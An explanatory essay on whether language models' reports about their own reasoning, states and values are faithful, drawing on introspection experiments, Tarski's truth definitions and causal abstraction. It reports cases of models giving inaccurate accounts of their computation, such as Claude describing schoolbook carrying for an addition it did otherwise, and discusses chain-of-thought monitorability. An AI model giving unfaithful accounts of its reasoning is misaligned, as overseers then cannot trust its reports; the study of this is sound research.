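# Can a language model's reports about its own values and reasoning be faithful?

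## What a language model can report about itself

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People often ask these assistants how they reached an answer, why they preferred one option to another, whether they are sure, and what they care about. The assistants answer readily. A *self-report* is any text a model produces about its own reasoning, states, behaviour or values.

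Accurate self-reports would be useful to developers. Developers test a model's behaviour before release, but the tests cover only a small part of the situations that will arise in use, and long tasks with many tools are especially expensive to stage. As Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves*, developers may then want to ask the model what it would do. Its answer helps only if it describes that particular model, and whether it can depends on how the model produces the answer.

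### How a model produces text

The program first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), one common method keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of *layers*. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has twelve layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions, so that the list for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" stands for. A small neural network then reworks each list separately. The list at one layer and one position is called an *activation*. This arithmetic depends on the model's parameters, which number from millions to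 more than a trillion. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model.

From the last activation the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

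P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different occasions, and the same answer can get different explanations.

A language model generates a self-report by the same process it uses to generate a recipe. The standard design has no separate channel for questions about the model. Any accurate information in the report about the *underlying computation*, the numerical process that produced a given output, must come from the parameters, the text so far, or earlier activations through attention.

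A model's activations contain information that its text doesn't. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a small set of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that can be active while the model writes something else. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can name what is in this set when a user asks what it is thinking about. It is less able to report its other internal patterns. Claude can therefore report some of its computation, but there is no reason to assume that the part it can report is the part that produced its answer.

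### How training shapes what it writes

Training begins with *pretraining*. The developer gathers text, often trillions of tokens, and adjusts initially random parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and writes in a particular tone. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

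Automatic checks are central to training *reasoning models*, which write out their working, often at length, before they answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that made this kind of training prominent from 2024 on. The written working is called the *chain of thought*, and each of its tokens goes back into the network as input, so later tokens can build on it.

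*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model puts its working between two markers and its final answer in a box. A program gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, so the content of the working doesn't directly affect the score. Training favours any working that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not it accurately describes the model's computation. The training prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes the working as something the assistant does "in the mind", but rewarding right answers doesn't check whether that description is accurate.

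### Three kinds of self-report

The working a model writes before its answer is one kind of self-report. Suppose a user asks whether 391 is prime. The model writes, "391 is 400 minus 9, which is 17 times 23, so it is not prime," and then answers "No." As a self-report, the working implies that the answer came from this factorisation. This is true only if the "No" depends on the working, so that changing the working could change the answer. If the model's activations had already fixed the answer when it had read only the question, the self-report is false even though the arithmetic is correct.

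A model's explanation of an earlier choice is faithful only if it identifies the features of the input that raised the probability of that choice when the model made it. Suppose a user shows a model two translations of a poem, the model prefers the second, and the user asks why. The model answers, "It keeps the rhythm of the original." Rhythm may have led to the choice, or the model may favor whichever option comes last and would have preferred the other translation if the user had reversed the order. An accurate explanation is possible while the conversation remains in the input, because attention can still reach the activations from the moment of choice. But the model can also produce a plausible reason from the text of the poem and the choice alone.

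A model can also make claims about its states, dispositions and values. If a user asks about putting all their savings into one company, the model might reply, "I'm not sure about this one. I'm cautious with money, and I care more about your security than about a quick gain." Here the model claims a state (uncertainty), a disposition (caution with money) and a value (putting the user's security above a quick gain).

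"I'm not sure" is a claim about the model's current state. It would be true if the model's activations, or the probabilities they produce, reflected uncertainty, for instance if no answer were much more probable than the rest. Such claims can have a basis in fact. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reviews work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can distinguish questions they are likely to answer correctly from questions they are not.

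A model that says "I'm cautious with money" is describing a disposition, which is a pattern across many situations and isn't contained in any single run of the network. Researchers can measure such a pattern as a rate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse, so they knew which tendency each model had been given. The models could then report the new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. It is still unclear what made these reports accurate. The models may have had some access to the tendency, or the same training may have instilled both the tendency and a habit of describing themselves that way.

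The claim to care about the user's security is the hardest to match with a fact. The fact could be a pattern in what the model does when security and gain conflict, or an internal state that produces the pattern. It is also unclear whether the value would belong to the network or to the persona, the character that the trained model writes as.

### Why the reports come whether or not they are accurate

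A model could write fluent self-reports even if its activations contained no information about its values or reasoning. Its pretraining text is full of people describing themselves in diaries, interviews, forum posts and worked solutions to exam questions. A model that predicts text well has learned the likely continuations of a sentence that begins "I went with the second one because", but the people who wrote such sentences were describing human choices. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation and does not separately check whether it is true of the model.

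Developers then train the model on how to speak about itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and says that this description plays a crucial role in training. The effect shows up in particular phrases. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, often answered questions about its experiences with lines such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". When Anthropic searched for the training data that had most influenced these lines, it often found material about Claude's character, especially about uncertainty over consciousness. In its account, quoted in the forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, Anthropic concedes that the model's attraction to the topic appears excessive.

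OpenAI has made similar choices. In The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, an OpenAI employee explains that when ChatGPT answers small talk with "I'm fine", it is following a conversational convention, not expressing a feeling. The company also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, the revised version encourages the model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious, whereas previously the model was supposed to deny it outright. A model trained on the new policy would describe itself differently from its predecessor even if the two were alike in every way relevant to consciousness.

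A model's reports may still be true, just as children learn from adults how to say that something hurts and can go on to use the words correctly. But given the model's training history, its fluency is not evidence that its reports are accurate. Consistency is no better a guide. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding that models' descriptions of their own personality are stable and human-like but do not match their behaviour.

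### Confabulation in people

Psychologists knew this problem long before there were language models. *Confabulation* is a fluent, sincere-sounding explanation that does not derive from the process it claims to describe. *Stranger than Fiction*, following Coltheart and Turner, defines it as giving an answer without access to the true one and without meaning to deceive. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon". On average, this doubled how often they gave a related word, such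 as "Tide" when naming a detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs, yet explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about causes, and are right when the theory happens to fit the case.

They also proposed that a report shows awareness of a process only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This stricter test of self-knowledge applies directly to machines. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and then stated how five details, such as a spilled cup of coffee, had affected their ratings. Observers who had seen only a summary of each detail gave nearly the same answers. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence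 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), while the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31.

People pass the test in some settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then state how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between the stated weights and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies for homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. Morris and colleagues argue that older studies of such choices underestimated people's accuracy by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes together, which only 40% of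 their own participants did. Their result doesn't contradict the stockings finding, because a listed attribute is a more obvious candidate for a reason than an item's place on a table.

Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar control on language models. They measured how twelve models (some were the same model with and without reasoning) behaved in nine evaluations, and asked each to predict its own rates, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. These results are poor evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer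 with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

Results on some other tasks are better. In *Worth the Weight*, models and people chose between homes and then stated how much weight they had given each feature. ChatGPT-4o did worse than the people, but three more advanced models, including ChatGPT-5, did as well or better. Reporting the weights behind a set of choices is a narrower task than predicting one's behavior across many kinds of situations, and doing it well does not by itself rule out that the models inferred the weights from their choices.

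### Two questions

Results like these describe particular models, so they leave open whether any system could do better in principle when the computation it describes must also produce the description. Logic and computability theory contain theorems about what a system can state, prove or compute about itself, but these limit a language model only if it meets their premises.

If language models can report accurately on themselves, the next question is how often current models do so, and for which kinds of claim. Researchers cannot answer this through conversation alone, because a confabulated answer can read exactly like an introspective one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore planted known concepts in the activations of Claude models and checked whether the models reported them. The models sometimes detected and named the concept, though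 Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". After a year of follow-up work by several groups, Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the experiments on a wide range of models and found that the results were "fairly messy" and that explanations other than introspection could account for much of the apparent success.

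## Object language and metalanguage

Whether a report is true depends on what its words refer to, which is easy to forget when the report is about words. Logicians deal with this by separating talk about the world from talk about language.

### Use and mention

When we say that Lassie is a helpful dog, we *use* the name to talk about a dog. When we say that "Lassie" is a six-letter word, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, we *mention* the name to talk about the word itself. Quotation marks are the usual way to mention an expression, because they turn it into a name for itself. This works for whole sentences too, as when we say that "Snow is white" has three words.

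When a model writes "I'm not sure", it uses those words. A researcher who asks whether "I'm not sure" was accurate mentions them, and needs some account of what would make them true.

### Convention T

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski worked out such an account in 1933 for artificial languages with exact rules. As Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, later explained less formally, a good definition of truth has to imply sentences like this one:

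"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side mentions the sentence and the right side uses it. The equivalence looks empty only because both sides are in English. "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" has the same form, but a reader who knows no German would learn something from it.

The general pattern is "X is true if and only if p", where p stands for any sentence of the language and X for a name of that sentence. Tarski required a definition of truth for a language to imply every equivalence of this pattern, a requirement known as *Convention T*. He called each equivalence a partial definition, since it explains what truth amounts to for one sentence. A language can have infinitely many sentences, so nobody can write all the partial definitions down. A finite definition must therefore yield them all, without relying on "true" or related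 notions that are still undefined. Convention T doesn't help anyone find out which sentences are true, so checking "Snow is white" still requires looking at snow.

Tarski called the language under discussion the *object language* and the language used to discuss it the *metalanguage*. The metalanguage needs a name for every sentence of the object language, a translation of each one, and logical words such as "if and only if". The labels are relative, because defining truth for the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage. Tarski kept the two apart because a language that can name its own sentences and call them true can also express "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction under ordinary logic. His undefinability theorem is a precise version of this argument.

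### A truth definition for a tiny language

Take a language L with two names, a and b, one predicate, F, and the signs ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Its grammar has three rules:

- Fa and Fb are sentences.
- If S is a sentence, so is ¬S.
- If S and R are sentences, so is (S ∧ R).

L therefore contains ¬Fa, (Fa ∧ Fb), ¬(Fa ∧ ¬Fb) and so on without end. So far these are only marks. An *interpretation* gives them a meaning, for example: a refers to the Moon, b refers to the Sun, and F applies to stars. The truth definition, in English, has a clause for each rule of the grammar:

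1. F followed by a name is true if and only if F applies to the thing the name refers to.
2. ¬S is true if and only if S is not true.
3. (S ∧ R) is true if and only if S is true and R is true.

"Refers to" and "applies to" here just mean looking something up in the interpretation.

Consider the sentence (Fb ∧ ¬Fa). By clause 3, it is true if and only if Fb is true and ¬Fa is true. By clause 1, Fb is true if and only if the Sun is a star. By clause 2, ¬Fa is true if and only if Fa is not true, and clause 1 makes Fa true if and only if the Moon is a star. Put together:

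"(Fb ∧ ¬Fa)" is true if and only if the Sun is a star and the Moon is not a star.

This is the equivalence that Convention T requires, and the astronomical facts make the sentence true. The same procedure works for every sentence of L, because clauses 2 and 3 always lead to shorter sentences, so the process must end at clause 1.

Clauses 2 and 3 apply the word "true" to those shorter sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* describes a standard way to turn such clauses into a single definition that doesn't use the word, so the definition need not be circular. A language with "every" needs one more step, because the part "x is a star" inside "every x is a star" is neither true nor false by itself. Tarski therefore first defined which objects *satisfy* such a part and then defined truth in terms of satisfaction.

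Truth in L is defined in English, and L itself has no word for truth and can't refer to its own sentences. Whether a sentence of L is true also depends on the interpretation. If a refers to the Sun and b to the Moon, (Fb ∧ ¬Fa) becomes false, although the string is the same. The version of the definition used today, which goes back to a 1956 paper by Tarski and Robert Vaught, makes this dependence explicit by defining truth relative to a structure that gives the names and predicates their meaning.

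The sentence "I'm not sure" also needs an interpretation. Two researchers could agree on every number in the network and still disagree about whether the sentence is true, if they differ over what "I" refers to or what counts as being unsure.

### What a model does with a sentence and what it claims about it

A language model's behaviour resembles both of Tarski's levels. It assigns a probability to any string of English, which is object-level behaviour. It also answers questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", and its answers are metalinguistic, meaning they are claims about a sentence.

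*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of measuring a model's word predictions. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check directly whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", or can quote the words and ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" Hu and Levy call the second method metalinguistic prompting. The two methods would give the same probabilities if a model reported its predictions perfectly, but they gave different ones for the six models tested, which came from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better on the tasks, and the two methods agreed less as the question looked less like plain word prediction.

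A wrong answer to a grammar question is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

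The comparison with Tarski is loose, however, because he kept the object language and the metalanguage separate, while a model answers questions about English in English. English is its own metalanguage, since it has names for its own sentences and its own word "true". Tarski thought the rules of English were too inexact to give a precise meaning to the question of whether it is consistent.

The network doesn't contain an object language either. Convention T requires a sentence on the right-hand side, but activations are only numbers, and a probability of 0.3 for the next word is not an assertion. Even the metalinguistic answer comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". But the difference between handling a sentence correctly and describing it correctly does carry over to the network. Many native speakers, for example, never make a mistake with a rule they couldn't state.

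### Do models have special access to their own probabilities?

If a model's answers about sentences draw on the same information as the probabilities it assigns to them, the answers should match those probabilities, and match them better than they match another model's. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this on 21 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral), with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models had to be open because the test requires their exact probabilities.

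The grammar experiment used 1,048 *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each pair, Song and colleagues computed a direct score,

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

A positive D means the model gives S₁ the higher probability. If S₁ is twenty times as probable as S₂, D is about 3. The researchers also computed a metalinguistic score, M, from the model's answers to eight prompts. Some prompts showed both sentences and asked which was better, and others asked about one sentence at a time. The model answered "1" or "2", and M measured how strongly it leaned towards the answer that favoured S₁. The researchers repeated each prompt with the options reversed, in case the model tended to pick one number regardless of the sentences.

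A model's answers about grammar can fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's, even without privileged access. Suppose one model was trained mostly on old novels and another mostly on chat logs. The first model's probabilities and its answers about grammar will both lean towards old novels, so they will match even if the model doesn't use its probabilities to answer. The test therefore needs models that are nearly identical. Some of the OLMo models differ only in their random seed, which changed the order of the same training data. If model A has privileged access, its M scores should track its own D scores more closely than they track the D scores of a model that differs only in seed.

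The two methods often disagreed about particular pairs, with agreement beyond chance of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the models were accurate by both methods, so they evidently understood the questions, and those with 70 billion parameters or more did better when asked than when measured directly. Because easy pairs can't reveal self-knowledge, Song and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. On these pairs, the correlation between M and D never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Among the OLMo models, a model's answers correlated slightly less with its own probabilities (about 0.134 on average) than with another model's (about 0.145).

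A regression across all the models led to the same conclusion. It predicted how well A's answers matched B's probabilities from how similar the probabilities of A and B were. After accounting for this similarity, there was no extra advantage when A and B were the same model, and unrelated models did slightly better than a model paired with itself.

The other experiment tested word prediction with 4,000 items, each made up of the beginning of a text and two possible last words of similar frequency. For example, a model had to choose between "marriage" and "fielder" to end "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing". A quarter of the items came from Wikipedia and a quarter from news published after the models' training. The rest were nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which had no right answer, so a model's answers couldn't match its probabilities just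 because both were right. Again, a model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, and being the same model gave no further advantage.

Song and colleagues conclude that models have metalinguistic knowledge, but that it is separate from the knowledge they use to produce sentences. They note that their finding is a null result and that larger or closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes it as a finding about "some (smaller) models", although the largest had 405 billion parameters. The models Song and colleagues tested date from 2024, and nobody had trained them to report on themselves. Binder and colleagues did fine-tune models to predict their own answers, and found that a model predicted its own answers better than a different model did.

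### Is probability the right standard?

All of this assumes that string probability shows what a model knows. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that probability depends on much besides grammar. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending to "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". Only "water cold" breaks a rule of grammar. Yet in all eight models, endings like "cold laptops" lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical ones did, and endings like "cold tears" lowered it about as much. If they are right, a model could report its grammatical knowledge correctly and the grammar experiment would still count the report as a failure, because the report disagreed with the model's probabilities.

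Hu and colleagues have a reply, which starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message m in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but slips with some small probability e. For a pair that shares one message, approximately,

P(grammatical) ≈ (1 − e) × P(m)

P(ungrammatical) ≈ e × c × P(m),

where c is a factor they treat as constant. The probability of the message appears in both lines, so it cancels when the two are compared, and what remains depends on the grammar. Without a shared message it doesn't cancel. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. In their English data, models chose the right sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs, but probability separated the sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up.

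On this account, the result for "cold laptops" is expected, since craving laptops is a different and much rarer message than craving water. Song and colleagues used closely matched pairs, so the reply largely protects their direct scores, but not completely. Even in a perfectly matched pair, the size of D depends on how often writers make the mistake being tested, and their correlations depend on that size as well as on which sentence scores higher.

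Work on activations strengthens the objection. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On linguists' test sentences, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did, and its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47). Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar signal in 25 models that probability, plausibility and other sentence properties did not fully explain.

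Probe scores may therefore be a better standard than string probability for judging a model's answers to "Is this sentence grammatical?" A model whose answers drew on the signal that the probes detect would be reporting something real about itself. A fairer version of the grammar experiment would compare a model's answers with its own probe scores and with those of a near-twin. However, the answers don't seem to use the signal fully, because Wang and colleagues' probes were also more accurate than the models' prompted judgments.

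Researchers can also avoid the dispute by asking a model about a quantity whose value is known. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) used *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged the temperature of their own sentences no more accurately than other models did. But this test is hard to pass by introspection, because the program applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can infer the setting only from the resulting text.

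Word prediction is a better case. Four of the six prompts in that experiment asked which word was likely to come next or which option the model was more likely to produce. Those questions are directly about the model's probabilities, which the network computes itself, so the probabilities don't have to serve as a proxy for knowledge of grammar. The models still showed no special access to those probabilities.

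## What makes a self-report faithful

Song and colleagues could check a model's answers about sentences by comparing them with the model's probabilities. Most self-reports have no such number to compare with. When a model writes "I compared the two dates and chose the earlier one", it describes a process, but inside the network there is only arithmetic on long lists of numbers, with nothing labeled "date" or "compared".

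Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what in the computation produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against confusing this with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who is given a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which could be worse than having no explanation. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. Few users would accept "I preferred the second translation because it came second", even if the model does favour whichever option comes last.

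People's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the raters don't know how the model reached its answer, and that if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation.

### What faithfulness is not

A faithful report can leave things out. Suppose a model recommends a hotel "because it is near the station", when both the location and the hotel's place at the top of the list raised the probability of that choice. The report is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the hotel's place on the list. A complete report, which names both factors, becomes unfaithful if it also cites one that played no part, such as quiet rooms.

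Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness, especially in experiments that plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. A network spreads its computation over many activations, so any account in ordinary sentences has to compress it. But a compressed report can still be false. "Because it is near the station" suggests that the location affected the choice of hotel, which is false if the model would have recommended the top hotel wherever it was.

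Sincerity means saying what one believes. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were sincere when they denied that position had affected their choice of stockings, but they were wrong. A shopper who believed she had chosen by quality, but joked that she just took the pair on the right, might have been insincere and correct. Sincerity is harder to apply to a language model, because someone would first have to find a belief in the model that is separate from what it writes.

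A report can also fit all of a model's behaviour and still be unfaithful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the steps match as well. A model that has memorised the multiplication table might write that it found 6 × 7 by adding six sevens. Its answers would always agree with that procedure, even though it did no addition. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness relied on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and the memorised table is a counterexample. A report that is faithful to one run may also fail to predict the next. For example, a model may correctly report that rhythm decided its choice between two translations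 today, and choose by position tomorrow.

A report can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in the input, supposedly to show what a model relied on. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights never show what the model relied on.

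Faithful reports can be of little use to someone monitoring a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when it omits key factors. Too much detail is also a problem, since a printout of every activation would be accurate and complete, but no monitor could read it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which formally defines a faithful interpretation, notes that every circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

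### Stricter definitions

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should come in degrees, because an explanation simpler than the process it describes loses information and must therefore go wrong on some inputs. They offered no formal definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate results it gives for each layer match the model's activations at that layer.

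Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, asks for more. She calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency", and explains the phrase with a model that makes medical diagnoses:

- *Self-consistency* means that the model's descriptions of itself are accurate. If it tends to change its diagnosis to agree with the user, it should report that the user's suggestion influenced it.
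- *Causal* means that a change in the behaviour changes the description. If further training makes the model less eager to agree, its reports should reflect that. Li would also like the reverse to hold, so that training a model to state that it ignores users' suggestions makes it ignore them.
- *Privileged* means that the model describes itself better than another model could with the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

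Li concedes that nobody may be able to guarantee the causal link for every kind of change. Her definition overlaps with the criteria in Lindsey's experiments, and both require more than a true report. A model might have read in its developer's documentation that it gives in to users too easily. Its report of this habit would be true, but would not change if retraining removed the habit. A model could also infer the habit from its earlier answers in the conversation, as any outsider could. Neither report would be introspective in Li's sense, but both would be accurate, which is enough for many purposes.

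### Levels of description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 for describing information-processing machines at three levels. The *computational* level describes the problem the machine solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the steps it takes and how it represents the quantities involved, and the *implementation* level describes the physical operations that carry out those steps. When a model is given "36+59=" and produces "95", one can truthfully describe the same run as adding two numbers, as working out digits by some procedure, or as a long series of matrix multiplications. Developers can inspect every number in their networks, so they know the implementation level almost completely, but they don't know the algorithm.

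A self-report is therefore true or false only relative to a level and to a mapping from its words to parts of the network. The mapping is like an interpretation of a sentence such as (Fb ∧ ¬Fa), which is true or false only once its names refer to something.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the network out of *features*, activation patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and worked out which features had driven the answer. They found two parallel pathways. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The rough size and the last digit together gave 95.

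The stand-in only approximates the network, so the researchers also intervened on the model. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features were also active in other settings, such as when the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, as it should if the features do this part of the addition.

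The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had described the method schools teach, which is explained many times in its training text. It learned to add through a different part of its training, and nothing required its explanation to match its method.

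The model's report is true at the computational level, since the model did add 36 and 59. The report doesn't cover the implementation level. It is false at the algorithmic level, although it is right that the network used the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. The network got the first digit from a rough estimate of the whole sum, not by carrying a 1 and adding the tens.

Even the algorithmic level allows more than one description. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. The Anthropic researchers regard the features they identified as rougher and finer versions of that method, so both descriptions may be right.

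Someone could defend Claude's report in a similar way. A rough sum near 92 already reflects the carried 1, because without it the tens would only make 80, so perhaps the carry is in the network in another form. To settle this, we need a rule for when a word in a report corresponds to something in the network.

### Testing a report by swapping activations

The theory of *causal abstraction* provides such a rule. It treats the report and the network as systems of causes and effects. The report counts as true if changing a quantity in its account has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z.

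Suppose a model that adds three numbers reports, "I added the first two, then added the third." This describes an algorithm with an intermediate quantity, s:

s = x + y

answer = s + z

We can test the report by running the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and on (4, 0, 9), where it is 13. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace whatever represents s with its value from the run on (4, 0, 9). This is called an *interchange intervention*. If the report is true, the network should now add 4 and 3 and give 7. If the model had instead added the last two numbers first, swapping that sum would give 1 + 9 = 10, and if it had started with the first and third, the result would be 13 + 2 = 15. Some inputs can't distinguish these algorithms. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) for the second run, and with those numbers all three algorithms give 12.

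Now take a small network with two activations between input and output:

h₁ = 3(x + y) + 2z

h₂ = 2(x + y) + z

output = h₁ − h₂

The output is always x + y + z. Neither activation equals the sum s = x + y, but the two together determine it, since s = 2h₂ − h₁. They also determine z, which equals 2h₁ − 3h₂. The following table shows the effect of replacing parts of the run on (1, 2, 3) with parts of the run on (4, 0, 9).

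| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| (4, 0, 9) | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| (1, 2, 3) with h₁ from the other run | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| (1, 2, 3) with h₂ from the other run | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| (1, 2, 3) with s from the other run | 18 | 11 | 7 |

In the last row, s becomes 4 while z stays at 3, and the two activations follow from their definitions. The output is 7, which matches the report, and the same holds for every other pair of inputs. So the report is true under the mapping that sends "the sum of the first two" to 2h₂ − h₁. No mapping makes the rival report, "I added the last two first", true of these activations. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same h₁ and h₂, but y + z is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so the activations don't contain that sum.

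In a real network nobody knows the right combination beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method that finds one by adjusting the mapping to make swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The fit is rarely perfect, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures it by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. This is the kind of graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to a GPT-2 model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tests five hypotheses for each layer. One is that the layer holds the three numbers separately, three are that it has already added a particular pair, and the last is that it holds the total.

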